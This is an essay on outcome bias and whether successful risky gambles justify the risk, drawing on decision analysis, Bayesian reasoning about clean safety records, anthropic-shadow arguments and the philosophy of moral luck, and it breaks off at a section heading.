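# Outcome bias in judging past technological gambles

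## Decisions, outcomes and acceptable risk

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision by its result when the result adds nothing to what the judge already knows about the decision. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), which reports a set of experiments, quotes the French logician Antoine Arnauld, who wrote in 1662 that people "fail to discriminate between fortune and wisdom". The bias matters in the history of technology because people often cite a dangerous experiment, vaccine or weapons test that ended well as proof that the risk was worth taking. Whether a good outcome can prove this depends on what makes a decision good and what makes a risk acceptable.

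Suppose a company runs a chemical plant beside a housing estate. The main pressure vessel has a crack, and the plant's engineers estimate a 10% chance that it will burst in the next month. A burst would kill the 200 people who live closest. The director can shut the plant for a month to repair the vessel, which would lose the company a $4 million order, or she can keep the plant running, fill the order and repair the vessel afterwards. She keeps it running. The vessel holds for the month, the company is paid for the order and nobody is harmed.

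When she chose to run the plant, the expected toll was 20 deaths (a 10% chance of 200). The company stood to gain $4 million, or $200,000 for each expected death, and a repair would have removed the danger. Nothing that happened during the month changes those figures. If the vessel had burst, the town would have wanted her in prison for the same decision.

Decision analysts define decision quality as how good a choice was given the options, odds, stakes and information available when the chooser made it. The psychologist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, called every real decision a bet and held that it must be evaluated on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, says in a Stanford Engineering profile that the quality of what follows a decision is no measure of the decision. GDRC's *A Lexicon of Decision Making* gives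 the example of a person who buys a lottery ticket and wins. The win is a good outcome, but it doesn't show whether buying the ticket was sensible.

A choice and its result can each be good or bad, which gives four combinations. The statistician Mark Otto names them in *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column in Amstat News, the American Statistical Association's magazine. A director who repairs the vessel and reopens on time has a "deserved win". If she repairs it and the company then fails because it lost the order, that is a "bad beat", which is painful but no reason to choose differently next time. A director who runs the cracked vessel and sees it burst gets her "just deserts". The director in the example, whose cracked vessel held, had "dumb luck". Otto thinks this combination does the most damage, because she is rewarded before anybody has noticed what was wrong with the choice.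 Her success also gives her a precedent for running the next cracked vessel.

Real decisions are harder to sort. Otto describes a scheme for setting duck-hunting seasons in which a statistical model, built partly to learn from its own results, recommended generous hunting in a dry year when ducks were few. The technical team uneasily accepted the recommendation, and later learned that none of the regulators had taken the full season they were allowed. Otto does not know whether to call this a deserved win or dumb luck. People judging a decision tend to use its result as a stand-in for its quality, because the result is easy to see and the quality takes work to establish.

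Poker players call that habit "resulting". *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a National Academies guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, describes the poker player's rule that the correct play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%. The comparison is useful but limited, because a player plays thousands of hands, so luck evens out, and a losing hand loses only some chips. A decision about a cracked vessel beside 200 people isn't repeated often enough for luck to even out, and far more is at stake. A 90% chance of success would be excellent in poker but was terrible for the estate, so a judge who looks only at the odds of success will miss most of what was wrong with the director's choice.

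### Outcome bias and hindsight bias

Outcome bias is often accompanied by hindsight bias, in which people who know a result overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran an early experimental test of hindsight bias in 1975. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), the reprint of that work, calls it "creeping determinism", meaning that whatever happened comes to seem more or less inevitable.

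Two residents of the estate illustrate the difference between hindsight bias and outcome bias. One hears that the vessel held and concludes that any competent engineer would have put the risk at 2%. He has hindsight bias. He now believes the expected toll was 4 deaths when it was 20, and he thinks better of the director because of that mistake. His neighbour has read the engineers' memo and accepts that the chance of failure was 10%, but she still says the director made the right call because it all worked out. She has outcome bias, because she judges the decision by its result even though she knows the risk.

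Baron and Hershey distinguish two ways a result can affect a verdict on a decision. It can change the judge's estimate of how probable the result was, which then changes the verdict, or it can change the verdict directly, even if the estimate stays the same. In ordinary life the two effects can add up and are hard to tell apart, so Baron and Hershey fixed the probabilities to isolate the direct effect. In five experiments, participants judged decisions, or the people who made them, more favourably after good results than after bad ones, even though they had all the decision-maker's information. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), a preregistered replication of the first experiment, reached the same conclusion with 692 participants instead of the original 20.

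The distinction matters in practice because a dated copy of the engineers' memo would correct the resident who remembers the risk as 2%, but would not change the view of his neighbour, who has already read it.

### What the decision-maker knew and what the judge knows

To say when a result may fairly count, Baron and Hershey sort information about a decision by who holds it and when. Actor Information is what only the decision-maker knew, at the time of the decision. Judge Information is what only the judge knows, at the time of judging. Joint Information is what both know. (The actor and the judge may be the same person at different times, as when the director looks back on her own choice.)

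In the plant case, the Joint Information is the engineers' 10% estimate, the 200 people in range and the value of the order. Suppose the director had also seen an ultrasound scan, which she never published, showing a shallower crack than the engineers had assumed. That scan would be Actor Information. The fact that the vessel held is Judge Information.

Actor Information and Joint Information bear on the quality of the decision because the director could use them, and a judge can ask how well she weighed the scan and the 10%. When she chose, she could not have known that the vessel would hold. As Baron and Hershey put it, a result cannot by itself improve a decision unless the decision-maker is clairvoyant. A director also could not follow advice to run the plant if it is not going to burst.

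The same applies to later evidence about how large the risk was. Suppose a laboratory tests the old vessel a year afterwards and finds that the steel was unusually tough, so the chance of a burst had been nearer 1%. That should change how engineers assess other vessels from the same foundry, but the director did not know it when she decided. The prior risk, meaning the chance and size of harm as people could reasonably judge them before the act, still included a 10% chance of a burst, and she accepted that risk.

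The word "reasonably" means that a director who never asks for an inspection cannot excuse herself afterwards by saying that she knew of no danger. Declining to look was itself a choice, made with the information she had. Baron and Hershey note that one can always say after a bad result that the decision-maker should have gathered more facts or considered other options. They add that this criticism is equally sound or unsound when things turn out well; a bad result only makes people think of it.

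Baron and Hershey acknowledge that results have legitimate uses. The most important is when the judge does not know what the decision-maker knew. If the townspeople have never heard of the scan, the vessel's survival is weak evidence that the director had private reasons for confidence, and a burst would be evidence that she had ignored a warning. Without other information, it is fair to presume that bad decisions caused a space-shuttle accident. Punishing people more heavily for worse consequences can make sense for a similar reason, because courts seldom learn exactly what the accused knew, and the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. People can also learn about the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions, just as they can learn about an unknown deck by drawing cards from it.

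The outcome is evidence of what the director knew only while the judge lacks some of the facts. Once the memo, the scan and the minutes of the meeting are public, the outcome adds nothing to that evidence, and a judge who still rates her more highly for it is making a mistake. When a gamble succeeds, however, the facts tend to stay incomplete. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well. Investigators would have had the scan within a week of a burst, but if the month passes without one, the scan stays in a drawer and the town goes on inferring that the director must have known what she was doing.

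### When a risk is acceptable

A skilful decision can still wrong somebody. The National Academies judge a decision partly by whether it fits the facts and partly by whether it fits the values of the decision-maker or the organisation. A director who cared only about revenue, in a company that did too, might meet that standard. The people on the estate would reasonably want to judge the decision by whether the risk was acceptable for them.

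Regulators have looked for a test of acceptable risk for decades, often a single number. *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1980) is a guide to the methods, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. *Acceptable Risk* (Fischhoff, 1994) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the standards then in force and could find no fixed level of risk that was acceptable in every case. The agency instead listed the considerations that seemed to matter: how certain and how severe the risk is, whether the health effect is reversible, how familiar the risk is, whether people take it on voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them, what the activity is good for, and what the alternatives would bring.

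Fischhoff explains that no single number can define acceptable risk, because people choose between courses of action that carry risks rather than accepting risks one at a time. The same driver may overtake a slow lorry to save ten minutes, but wait to set out until the bars have closed and the drunks have gone home. Each choice is sensible given what the driver gains by taking the risk and would have to give up to avoid it. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) traces the same division in the psychology of risk. Some models are built on possible outcomes and their probabilities, while work by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein examines the qualities that make some hazards feel worse than others.

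Two gambles with the same odds and the same death toll can therefore deserve different judgments. The plant can be compared with a village of 200 people below a mountain lake. Heavy rain has filled the lake, snow has closed the only road until spring, and engineers estimate a 50% chance that the lake will burst its bank before then. They can drain it through a cut in the bank, but there is a 10% chance that the cut will give way and drown everyone. The villagers hear the figures and vote for the cut.

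| | The cracked vessel | The mountain lake |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of disaster | 10% | 10% |
| Size of harm | 200 deaths | 200 deaths |
| Benefit | $4 million to the company | Removes a 50% chance of the same flood |
| Alternative | Repair the vessel and lose the order | Wait for spring under the lake |
| Reversibility | Deaths are permanent, though the director can shut the plant on any day | Deaths are permanent, and nobody can stop the water once it runs |
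| Who bears the risk | Neighbours, few of whom gain anything | The people who gain from it |
| Agreement | Nobody asked the neighbours | The adults voted, and parents chose for their children |

Making the cut lowers the expected toll from 100 deaths to 20, while running the plant raises it from about zero to 20. The cut is slightly less reversible, since the director could have changed her mind halfway through the month, but that doesn't come close to justifying her decision. If the cut gave way and the village drowned, making it would still have been the right choice, though that would be hard to say to a surviving relative.

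The criteria do not settle every case, because people disagree about how to combine them. Suppose the order at the plant were worth $4 billion, or $200 million for each expected death. That is far more than the value cost-benefit analysts usually place on a life, so an analyst who adds up gains and losses across society might approve. The usual defence is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. Fischhoff objects that they need not actually do so, and that the losers may reasonably suspect they will lose again next time. He considers a technology's risk acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. The $4 billion plant would meet this standard only if the neighbours got enough of the money, or something else they value, to make the risk worthwhile for each of them.

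This is a demanding rule, and Fischhoff concedes that nobody can apply it literally, because some pollutants reach everyone on Earth and regulators cannot interview them all. Regulators can find out roughly what trade-offs most people would accept if they understood them, and he thinks this should inform a political process but cannot replace it. But the rule does separate cases that look the same in an average. A standard may cap the lifetime risk at a plant's boundary at one in a million. The same cap applies to a worker who chose to live by the gate, accepting the risk in return for cheap housing and a short commute, and to a child whose parents could not afford to leave when the plant arrived, and who neither agreed to the risk nor gets anything for it.

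None of these criteria depends on the outcome. A judge can fill in every row of the table before knowing whether the vessel will hold or the cut will give way, provided that somebody has recorded the odds, the alternatives and the wishes of the people at risk.

Several kinds of evidence help in judging real gambles. Probability theory shows how much a single success should change an estimate of the odds. Experiments and opinion surveys show how people respond to a success in practice. Mortality tables, trial records and safety calculations can establish what decision-makers knew and whether their reasoning was sound. Incident reports, including those that AI developers now publish, sometimes reveal near-failures behind an apparently clean record.

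## What probability theory lets a good outcome show

The engineers' 10% in the plant example could have been a compromise between two groups. Suppose half of them thought the crack was shallow and put the risk of a burst that month at 1%, while the other half thought it was deep and put the risk at 20%. The director had no reason to trust either group more, so she gave each an even chance of being right, which made the overall risk 10.5%. The vessel then held. That is some evidence that the crack was shallow, and Bayes' rule, the theorem for how evidence should change a belief, shows how much.

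Bayes' rule weights each hypothesis by how probable it made the outcome. A vessel with a shallow crack had a 99% chance of holding, and one with a deep crack had an 80% chance.

P(shallow, given that it held) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.55

The success should raise the director's confidence from 50% to about 55%. She should put the risk of running an identical vessel for another month at 9.5%, down from 10.5%.

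A success changes the belief so little because both camps expected the vessel to hold. A burst is twenty times as likely with a deep crack as with a shallow one, so it would have cut the probability of a shallow crack from 50% to about 5%. It would take about fourteen successes to offset one burst.

Suppose the company has ten plants with the same vessel and the same crack, and all ten vessels hold. The chance of this is 90% if the cracks are shallow (0.99 to the tenth power) and 11% if they are deep. The probability that the cracks are shallow rises to about 89%. The remaining 11% chance that they are deep leaves the risk for the next vessel at about 3%, three times what the optimistic camp claimed. A sceptic who gave the optimists only a 10% chance of being right would raise it to 48% after the same ten successes.

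A success refutes a claim outright only if the claim was that disaster was certain. It provides almost no evidence about which of two small risk estimates is correct. If the camps had disagreed over whether the risk was 1% or 0.1%, ten successes would have raised the director's confidence in the lower figure from 50% to 52%.

These figures apply only if all she learns is that the vessel held. Suppose inspectors open it afterwards and find that the crack has grown almost through the wall. This happens without a burst to 30% of deep cracks and 2% of shallow ones, so the probability that the crack was shallow when she made her choice falls to about 6%. Although nobody was hurt, the month was a near miss, and she should be more worried at the end of it than at the start.

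### A record without failures

Often nobody has two neat hypotheses to compare, only a run of trials in which nothing went wrong. An analyst can then ask how high the risk could have been before such a run became surprising. If the risk in each trial is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians exclude a value of p at 95% confidence if it would have produced so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The highest risk that remains is the one for which

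(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest risk per trial not excluded | Expected deaths per trial at that risk, with 200 people in range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 190 |
| 10 | 26% | 52 |
| 100 | 3% | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6 |
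| 3,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.0002 |

One clean trial excludes only risks above 95%. To exclude a risk of one in a million, the company would need about three million clean months, which would take one vessel 250,000 years. No new technology has a record like that, so anyone who claims so low a risk for an untried machine must rely on theory, calculation or a comparison with something older.

Excluding a risk at 95% confidence also doesn't mean being 95% sure that the true risk is lower. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024), a philosopher's paper on estimating extinction risk, gives the example of a patient, Jones, and a test that misses fewer than 1 in 100 people with a disease. A negative result rules out the disease at 99% confidence. But if Jones's doctors were already 99.9% sure he was ill, and the test misses exactly 1 in 100, they should still be about 91% sure after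 the negative result. Similarly, engineers with strong independent reasons to fear a vessel may reasonably go on fearing it after a clean record.

### How a clean record can mislead

The bound assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose cracked vessels burst only in heatwaves, and a heatwave comes in one month out of ten. If a hundred vessels all hold through one cool month, their record amounts to one trial because they shared the same weather, so the rule of three doesn't cap the risk at 3%. Even if a heatwave would burst every vessel, nine months in ten would produce the same clean record.

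The trials must also be alike. A vessel's survival at one pressure is poor evidence that it will survive twice that pressure, and a growing crack makes the tenth month more dangerous than the first. An AI developer's past releases without disaster are likewise poor evidence about the safety of a much more capable model.

Scaling up can cause harm even when the risk in each trial stays the same. Suppose a company gives a drug to 1,000 patients and none of them has a serious reaction. The risk could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. If the company then gives the drug to ten million people, a risk that high would mean about 30,000 serious reactions.

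Finally, the harm must be of a kind that would have shown by now. If a drug causes cancer after fifteen years and the company follows its patients for one, the record will be clean whether or not the drug is safe. By Bayes' rule, that record does not change the belief, however many patients took part. If only part of the harm would show in time, the evidence is weaker in proportion. When that part is a tenth, the 20% and 1% risks of the plant example become visible risks of 2% and 0.1%, and ten successes move the belief from 50% to only about 55%, about as far as one success moves it when all the harm shows. The evidence is weakened in the same way when a harm happens promptly but nobody is looking for it.

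### When results are fair evidence about the chooser

Townspeople who haven't seen the director's evidence can use the same arithmetic to work out what they can learn from the result. Suppose half of all directors run a cracked vessel only after a scan has shown that the crack is shallow. The other half never scan, and they run a cracked vessel only when the crack is deep and they have missed the warning signs. The burst risk is again 1% for a shallow crack and 20% for a deep one. A month without a burst is then only weak evidence that this director is careful, raising the probability from 50% to 55%, while a burst cuts it to 5%.

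Baron and Hershey discuss a study in which nurses read about a colleague who left a bed rail down. In some versions the patient fell out of bed, and in others nothing happened. The nurses judged a fall to have been more probable, and the colleague more responsible, when the patient had fallen. Baron and Hershey point out that this may be a sensible inference rather than bias, because a fall suggests that the patient was restless and that the colleague could have noticed. They think judging by results is most useful when the decision-maker knew much that the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. A director who has just filled a $4 million order has such a motive.

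A long safe record is much stronger evidence than a single success. A director who has run a hundred such vessels without a burst is almost certainly careful, because a careless one would have about a 1 in 5 billion chance of that record. But if a laboratory has already burst thousands of identical vessels and established that the risk is 10%, we learn nothing about the odds from another result.

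In the 1990s researchers disagreed about how far the possibility of hidden information undermined studies of outcome bias. Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, criticised the research for failing to establish that judging by results is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism rests on a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning that because bad decisions lead to bad results, a decision with a bad result was bad.

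Suppose only 1 director in 100 is careless. By Bayes' rule, a burst raises the probability that this director is careless from 1% to about 17%. The burst is strong evidence against her, as Hershey and Baron's argument implies, but she is still probably careful. A judge is right to count the burst as evidence, but one who concludes that she must have been careless commits Lipshitz's fallacy by ignoring how rare careless directors are.

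Lipshitz also replied that researchers can study judgment by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias. Lipshitz and Barak (1995) did this in *Hindsight wisdom outcome knowledge and the evaluation of decisions*. They asked officers in the Israel Defense Force to evaluate military decisions that had succeeded or failed. The outcome affected the officers' judgments of the decision process and of how well the decision fitted the norms, and failures had a stronger effect than successes. When failures are rare, a failure is stronger evidence than a success, so this asymmetry is not in itself a sign of error. In *The outcome effect*, a review of the accounting research, Mertins, Salbador and Long (2013) still asked whether the subject needs the distinction between bias and fair inference. The distinction is needed if the aim is to say whether a gamble was justified.

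Hidden information cannot explain all of outcome bias. Baron and Hershey found the bias even when they gave participants everything the decision-maker knew. Brownback and Kuhn's *Understanding Outcome Bias* (2019) found that luck distorted people's judgments of how hard someone had worked, even when they could observe the effort perfectly.

### Risks that would kill everyone

If the vessel bursts and kills the 200 people nearest to it, the rest of the town can record the disaster, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Anyone who looks back over human history will therefore find no human extinction, whether or not extinction was likely. This effect is called observer selection, and philosophers disagree about whether it makes humanity's survival so far worthless as evidence that the risk was low.

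Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people underestimate the worst risks because nobody is left to observe the disasters that kill everyone. To illustrate their model, imagine 100 planets, each with a 50% chance of a vast volcanic eruption in a given million years, where an eruption gives the inhabitants a 10% chance of survival. Fifty planets have no eruption. Fifty have one, and the inhabitants survive on five of these. That leaves 55 planets with somebody to study the rocks, and the inhabitants of only five, about 9%, will find evidence of an eruption. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, was 5.5 times as high.

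In general, if a catastrophe has probability P and the chance of surviving it is Q, then P is (1 − P + PQ)/Q times the share that survivors observe. This factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people "should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to extinguish humanity. They use this to dispute the argument that particle colliders are safe because the Earth has survived natural cosmic rays.

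They also see a possible trace of the effect in the Earth's impact craters, which include no very large recent ones. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck in the last million years, no humans would be here to find its crater. Selection can also involve more than survival. Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, holds that the impact of 65 million years ago, which geologists link to a mass extinction, had to be roughly the size it was, neither smaller nor larger, for humans to exist. Estimates that rest on other evidence avoid the problem. Astronomers can work out the chance that a passing star will pull the Earth out of its orbit by studying nearby stars, without relying on the fact that it has never happened.

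Thomas objects that the model gives all 100 planets the same 50% risk, whereas people who study their own rocks don't know what kind of planet they live on and are trying to find out. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption is 50% in each million years, and 1,000 calm ones, where it is 10%. After ten million years, about 389 of the calm planets still have inhabitants, but only two or three of the dangerous ones do. The survivors who find exactly one eruption in their past live on about 39 calm planets and one dangerous planet.

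The people on the one dangerous planet have a record that makes it look far safer than it is, the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But survivors who find one eruption in ten periods should bet 39 to 1 that they are on a calm planet, where the true rate matches the rate they observe. The odds would be the same if eruptions never killed anyone, because the 10% chance of surviving one eruption applies equally to both kinds of planet. Thomas argues that the case for an anthropic shadow neglects the base rate. Long survival is evidence that deadly events are rare, and this cancels the distortion in the record.

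He also makes the point with an example about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, a Martian who faces no danger from the Earth's volcanoes. Jill can study the Earth's history and conclude from its long survival that fatal eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything Jill knows, and the only difference is that he would not have existed if there had been a fatal eruption. Thomas argues that this gives Jack no reason to reach a different conclusion. An event that always kills everyone can never appear in the record of the people it threatens. Thomas compares such a record to seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row, where the chance of heads may not be exactly zero but is surely small.

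Selection does mislead when cases are picked by their outcome. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who follow a Mediterranean diet and observes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found ten such people even if the diet were unhealthy. If the researcher had chosen ten people at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. A collection of famous gambles that paid off has the same defect, because the gambles became famous by paying off.

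A forum post, *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, applies the calculation to the Cold War. It supposes that the chance of extinction by nuclear war was equally likely to have been 99% or 10%. The chance of survival was then 1% or 90%, so survival favours the lower risk by 90 to 1. The post gets this answer from both of the main rival rules for reasoning about one's own existence. One treats a person as a random draw from everyone who ever lives in the actual world, and the other gives more weight to possible worlds with more people. The rules agree here because every world in which somebody looks back on the Cold War has the same population.

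The "low" risk in this example is still a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity's survival is strong evidence that the chance was not 99%, but it barely helps distinguish 10% from 1%. If we start with even odds between those two, survival raises the probability of the 1% figure only to 52%. Survival alone therefore gives someone who thought in 1962 that the superpowers were running a 10% risk of extinction no reason to abandon that view.

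The post also cites an observation by Michael Vassar that would apply even if the anthropic shadow were real. A nuclear war would probably kill a great many people but not everyone, so if such wars were very likely, most people looking back would find one in their past. Milder versions of a disaster leave witnesses, so observer selection cannot explain their absence, which is evidence that they were not very likely.

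The dispute is not entirely settled. Thomas's argument depends on the principle that people should normally match their beliefs to the chances they know. Thomas (2021) defends this principle at length in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* but concedes that philosophers contest such principles. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another forum post, concludes that simply counting past catastrophes is "probably ok after all", although its author allows a high chance of having missed something. The rival rules can also disagree about how many people will live in the future. But the objections are convincing on the narrower question of whether surviving a risk is evidence that the risk was low. The claim that survivors can learn nothing from their survival treats them as if they had known they were alive before they looked at any evidence.

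The ordinary bounds therefore still hold. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the natural risk of extinction below about 1 in 67,000 a year. Thomas applies the same reasoning to vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy every planet it reached. The universe has existed for 13.7 billion years without one reaching the Earth, so he excludes an average interval between such events of less than about 4.5 billion years. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom wanted to avoid relying on survival. They reasoned that if such events were common, observers would probably live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed late. This gave a weaker bound of 2.5 billion years.

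These bounds apply only to hazards that were present all along. If people created a hazard a year ago, the uneventful year since then excludes only an annual risk above 95%, at 95% confidence.

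## The philosophical case for and against justification by success

A good result can lower our estimate of a past risk. Some philosophers think it can also justify a choice that nobody could have justified at the time. The modern debate began with papers that Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel published in 1976. Williams coined the phrase "moral luck". On Nagel's definition, it occurs when a significant part of what a person does depends on things beyond her control, yet others still judge her morally for it.

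### Gauguin's gamble

Williams's main example is a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin. This Gauguin cares about his family and knows that leaving will seriously harm them, but he goes to Tahiti because he believes he can become a real painter there. He cannot know beforehand whether he has the talent. Williams says that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*). Gauguin has a basis for thinking he was justified if he paints great pictures, but not if he turns out to be mediocre.

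Williams considers whether a moral rule could have justified Gauguin's choice in advance, and thinks every candidate fails. A rule that great artists may leave their families is useless to a man who doesn't yet know whether he is one. A rule for anyone convinced of his own greatness would also justify the self-deluded. Williams also rejects requiring the conviction to be reasonable, because he finds it absurd to imagine Gauguin consulting professors of art.

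This argument is much weaker for most technological gambles. Williams says Gauguin must wait for the outcome to know whether his choice was justified, because nothing could settle the matter earlier. The plant director had no such reason to wait, because engineers had given her a usable estimate of the risk from her cracked vessel. The argument has more force when a technology is so new that any estimate of its risk is close to a guess.

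Williams also limits which outcomes count. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, explains Williams's distinction between extrinsic failure, such as a shipwreck on the way to Tahiti, and intrinsic failure, in which Gauguin gets to paint but turns out not to be good enough. A shipwreck would leave him without a justification, but only his failure as a painter would show that he had been wrong to go. The same distinction ought to apply to successes. Suppose the director bet that the crack was shallow, and the vessel held only because a faulty gauge had kept the pressure at half its normal level. That success did not test her bet, so even on Williams's view it should not vindicate her.

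Gauguin's success also does not oblige his family to forgive him. Williams accepts that they may go on complaining, and Lang asks what the justification is then worth. He considers six readings and objects to all of them. If the value of the paintings justified Gauguin, it should not matter whether a shipwreck or a lack of talent prevented them. If self-fulfilment justified him, a man who was happy painting badly would be justified without succeeding at anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes Williams to be asking whether the choice was rational given Gauguin's own interests. On that reading, a vessel that holds might reconcile the director to her choice, but it gives the people on the estate no reason to accept it.

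### The lucky driver and the unlucky driver

Thomas Nagel, in *Moral Luck*, lists four ways in which luck affects what people are judged for, through their temperament, the situations they face, the earlier causes of their choices, and how their actions turn out. The last matters most for gambles. A lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked would reproach himself only slightly if nothing happened. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death, although his negligence was the same and he had no control over whether the child ran out.

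Nagel thinks such reactions are more than passing emotion, because people can predict them. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, as she runs upstairs, that she has done something awful if the baby has drowned and has merely been careless if not. In politics, he argues, the Decembrists, who led a revolt against Tsar Nicholas I in 1825, would be heroes if they had won. Because they lost, they bear some responsibility for the terrible punishment of the troops who followed them. Nagel says that a violent revolutionary who succeeds "will be justified by the outcome".

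This is close to what people mean when they say that a dangerous experiment was vindicated, but Nagel thinks some acts are so bad, or so risky, that no result could make them right. His prediction that a revolutionary will be a hero if he wins and a culprit if he loses also gives the revolutionary little help in deciding. To choose sensibly, he still has to assess the prior risk, including how likely he is to win and how much harm defeat would do.

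Nagel regards moral luck as a paradox and is not recommending that people judge by luck. It seems right that people should answer only for what they control, but applying that principle consistently would undermine almost every moral judgment, since nobody fully controls their own character or circumstances. He suggests that in cases of negligence, culpability looks like the product of the fault and the seriousness of the outcome. Taken literally, this would clear a drunk driver who hits nobody, because the seriousness of the outcome would be zero. Nagel does not accept that result, since he says this driver is just as reckless as one who kills.

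Enoch and Marmor, in *The Case Against Moral Luck*, argue that the paradox of moral luck comes from confusing several different judgments. In their example, Arnold and Brian both drive home drunk from a party and go through a red light. Arnold meets nobody, while Brian kills a pedestrian. Brian's case has the worse outcome, but whether he is more to blame than Arnold is a separate question. An earthquake that kills thousands is also worse than one that kills dozens, and nobody is to blame for the difference.

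Nagel's argument that Brian is more to blame than Arnold depends on the idea that results determine what a person has done, so that Brian has killed someone and Arnold has not. Enoch and Marmor reply that causing something doesn't make a person morally responsible for it. If the pedestrian had been about to invent a cure for AIDS, Brian would have prevented the cure, but few people would hold him responsible for millions of deaths. Enoch and Marmor think he is responsible for what he could have foreseen, which was that drunk driving might kill somebody, and Arnold could have foreseen the same.

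They then explain why it can still make sense to treat the two men differently. Punishment should depend on deterrence and the cost of punishing as well as on blameworthiness. An accident is also some evidence of worse driving. Michael Zimmerman, another philosopher who denies that luck affects how blameworthy someone is, distinguishes the degree of blame from its scope. Brian is to blame for more things than Arnold because he caused a death, but he is no more blameworthy.

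Enoch and Marmor openly assume that people are responsible only for what they control. They argue only that Nagel and Williams have not given strong enough reasons to drop this principle. Some philosophers still think Brian is more blameworthy, and Rosell, in *Decisió, justificació i retrospectivitat*, defends a corrected version of Williams's conclusions. Experiments can show that people blame Brian more, but not whether the extra blame is justified.

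This disagreement does little to justify a lucky gamble. Both sides accept that Arnold drove badly. If Nagel is right about the drivers, Arnold deserves less blame than Brian, but he still deserves no credit. Success justifies a gamble only if it turns a wrong choice into a right one, and only the examples of Gauguin and the revolutionaries are meant to show that this can happen.

### What one ought to do on the facts and on the evidence

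The resident who said the director made the right call because it all worked out might instead mean that running the plant was in fact the best thing to do. Since the vessel was going to hold, the director could fill the order, repair the crack afterwards and harm nobody.

Philosophers distinguish the fact-relative "ought", which depends on what would actually turn out best, from the evidence-relative "ought", which depends on what is reasonable to choose given the available evidence. The resident is right in the fact-relative sense. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Zimmerman calls the theory that moral obligation is fact-relative the Objective View, and cites G. E. Moore's theory as a version of it.

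Frank Jackson's doctor example is the best-known argument against the Objective View. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, quotes it in full. Jill, the doctor, is treating John for a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

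Suppose relief is worth 8 points, a complete cure 10 and death −10,000, and treat drug A's relief as certain. Drug A is then worth 8 points. Drugs B and C are each worth

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10,000) = −4,995

Jill should obviously prescribe drug A. But if B is in fact the cure, the Objective View implies that she ought to prescribe B and that prescribing A is wrong.

Ordinary ignorance doesn't create this problem, as a review of Zimmerman's *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* explains. A doctor who can't tell whether a drug will help or harm her patient may withhold it without believing that she is doing wrong, because she doesn't know what she ought to do. Jill, however, knows that drug A is not the best of the three. If the Objective View were true, a conscientious doctor in her position could do the sensible thing only by knowingly doing wrong.

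Some defenders of the Objective View accept this consequence. Mason cites Fred Feldman, who describes a case with the same structure and insists that the right act is the one that would actually be best. Others say that "ought" has several useful senses. Mason agrees that people use the word in different ways. Jill might later discover that blood type determines which drug is the cure, and say that the right thing would have been to prescribe B. That is a natural way to record a lesson for the next patient, but it isn't a criticism of her choice.

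If Jill prescribes B without any new evidence and John is cured, he is better off than if she had chosen properly, and in the fact-relative sense she did what she ought to have done. But she accepted a 50% chance of killing him to turn a partial cure into a complete one. Most people would want her to lose her licence, and they would be right even though John was delighted. The director's gamble has the same structure, with a smaller chance of harm and more people at risk.

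Evidence-relative judgment does not excuse a choice just because the chooser believed it was right. A director who sincerely believed that her vessels never burst would still have chosen badly. *Is Moral Obligation Objective or Subjective?* (Zimmerman 2006) defends a refined version of expected value, and rejects the views that people ought to do what actually has the most value or what they think has the most value. Mason uses the beliefs, probabilities and values of a reasonable person in the chooser's position, who need not be a perfect reasoner. *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"* adds that people must allow for their own fallibility, and gives the example of a well-meaning politician whose wishful thinking leads him to appease an aggressor.

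### Whether a risk can wrong people it never harms

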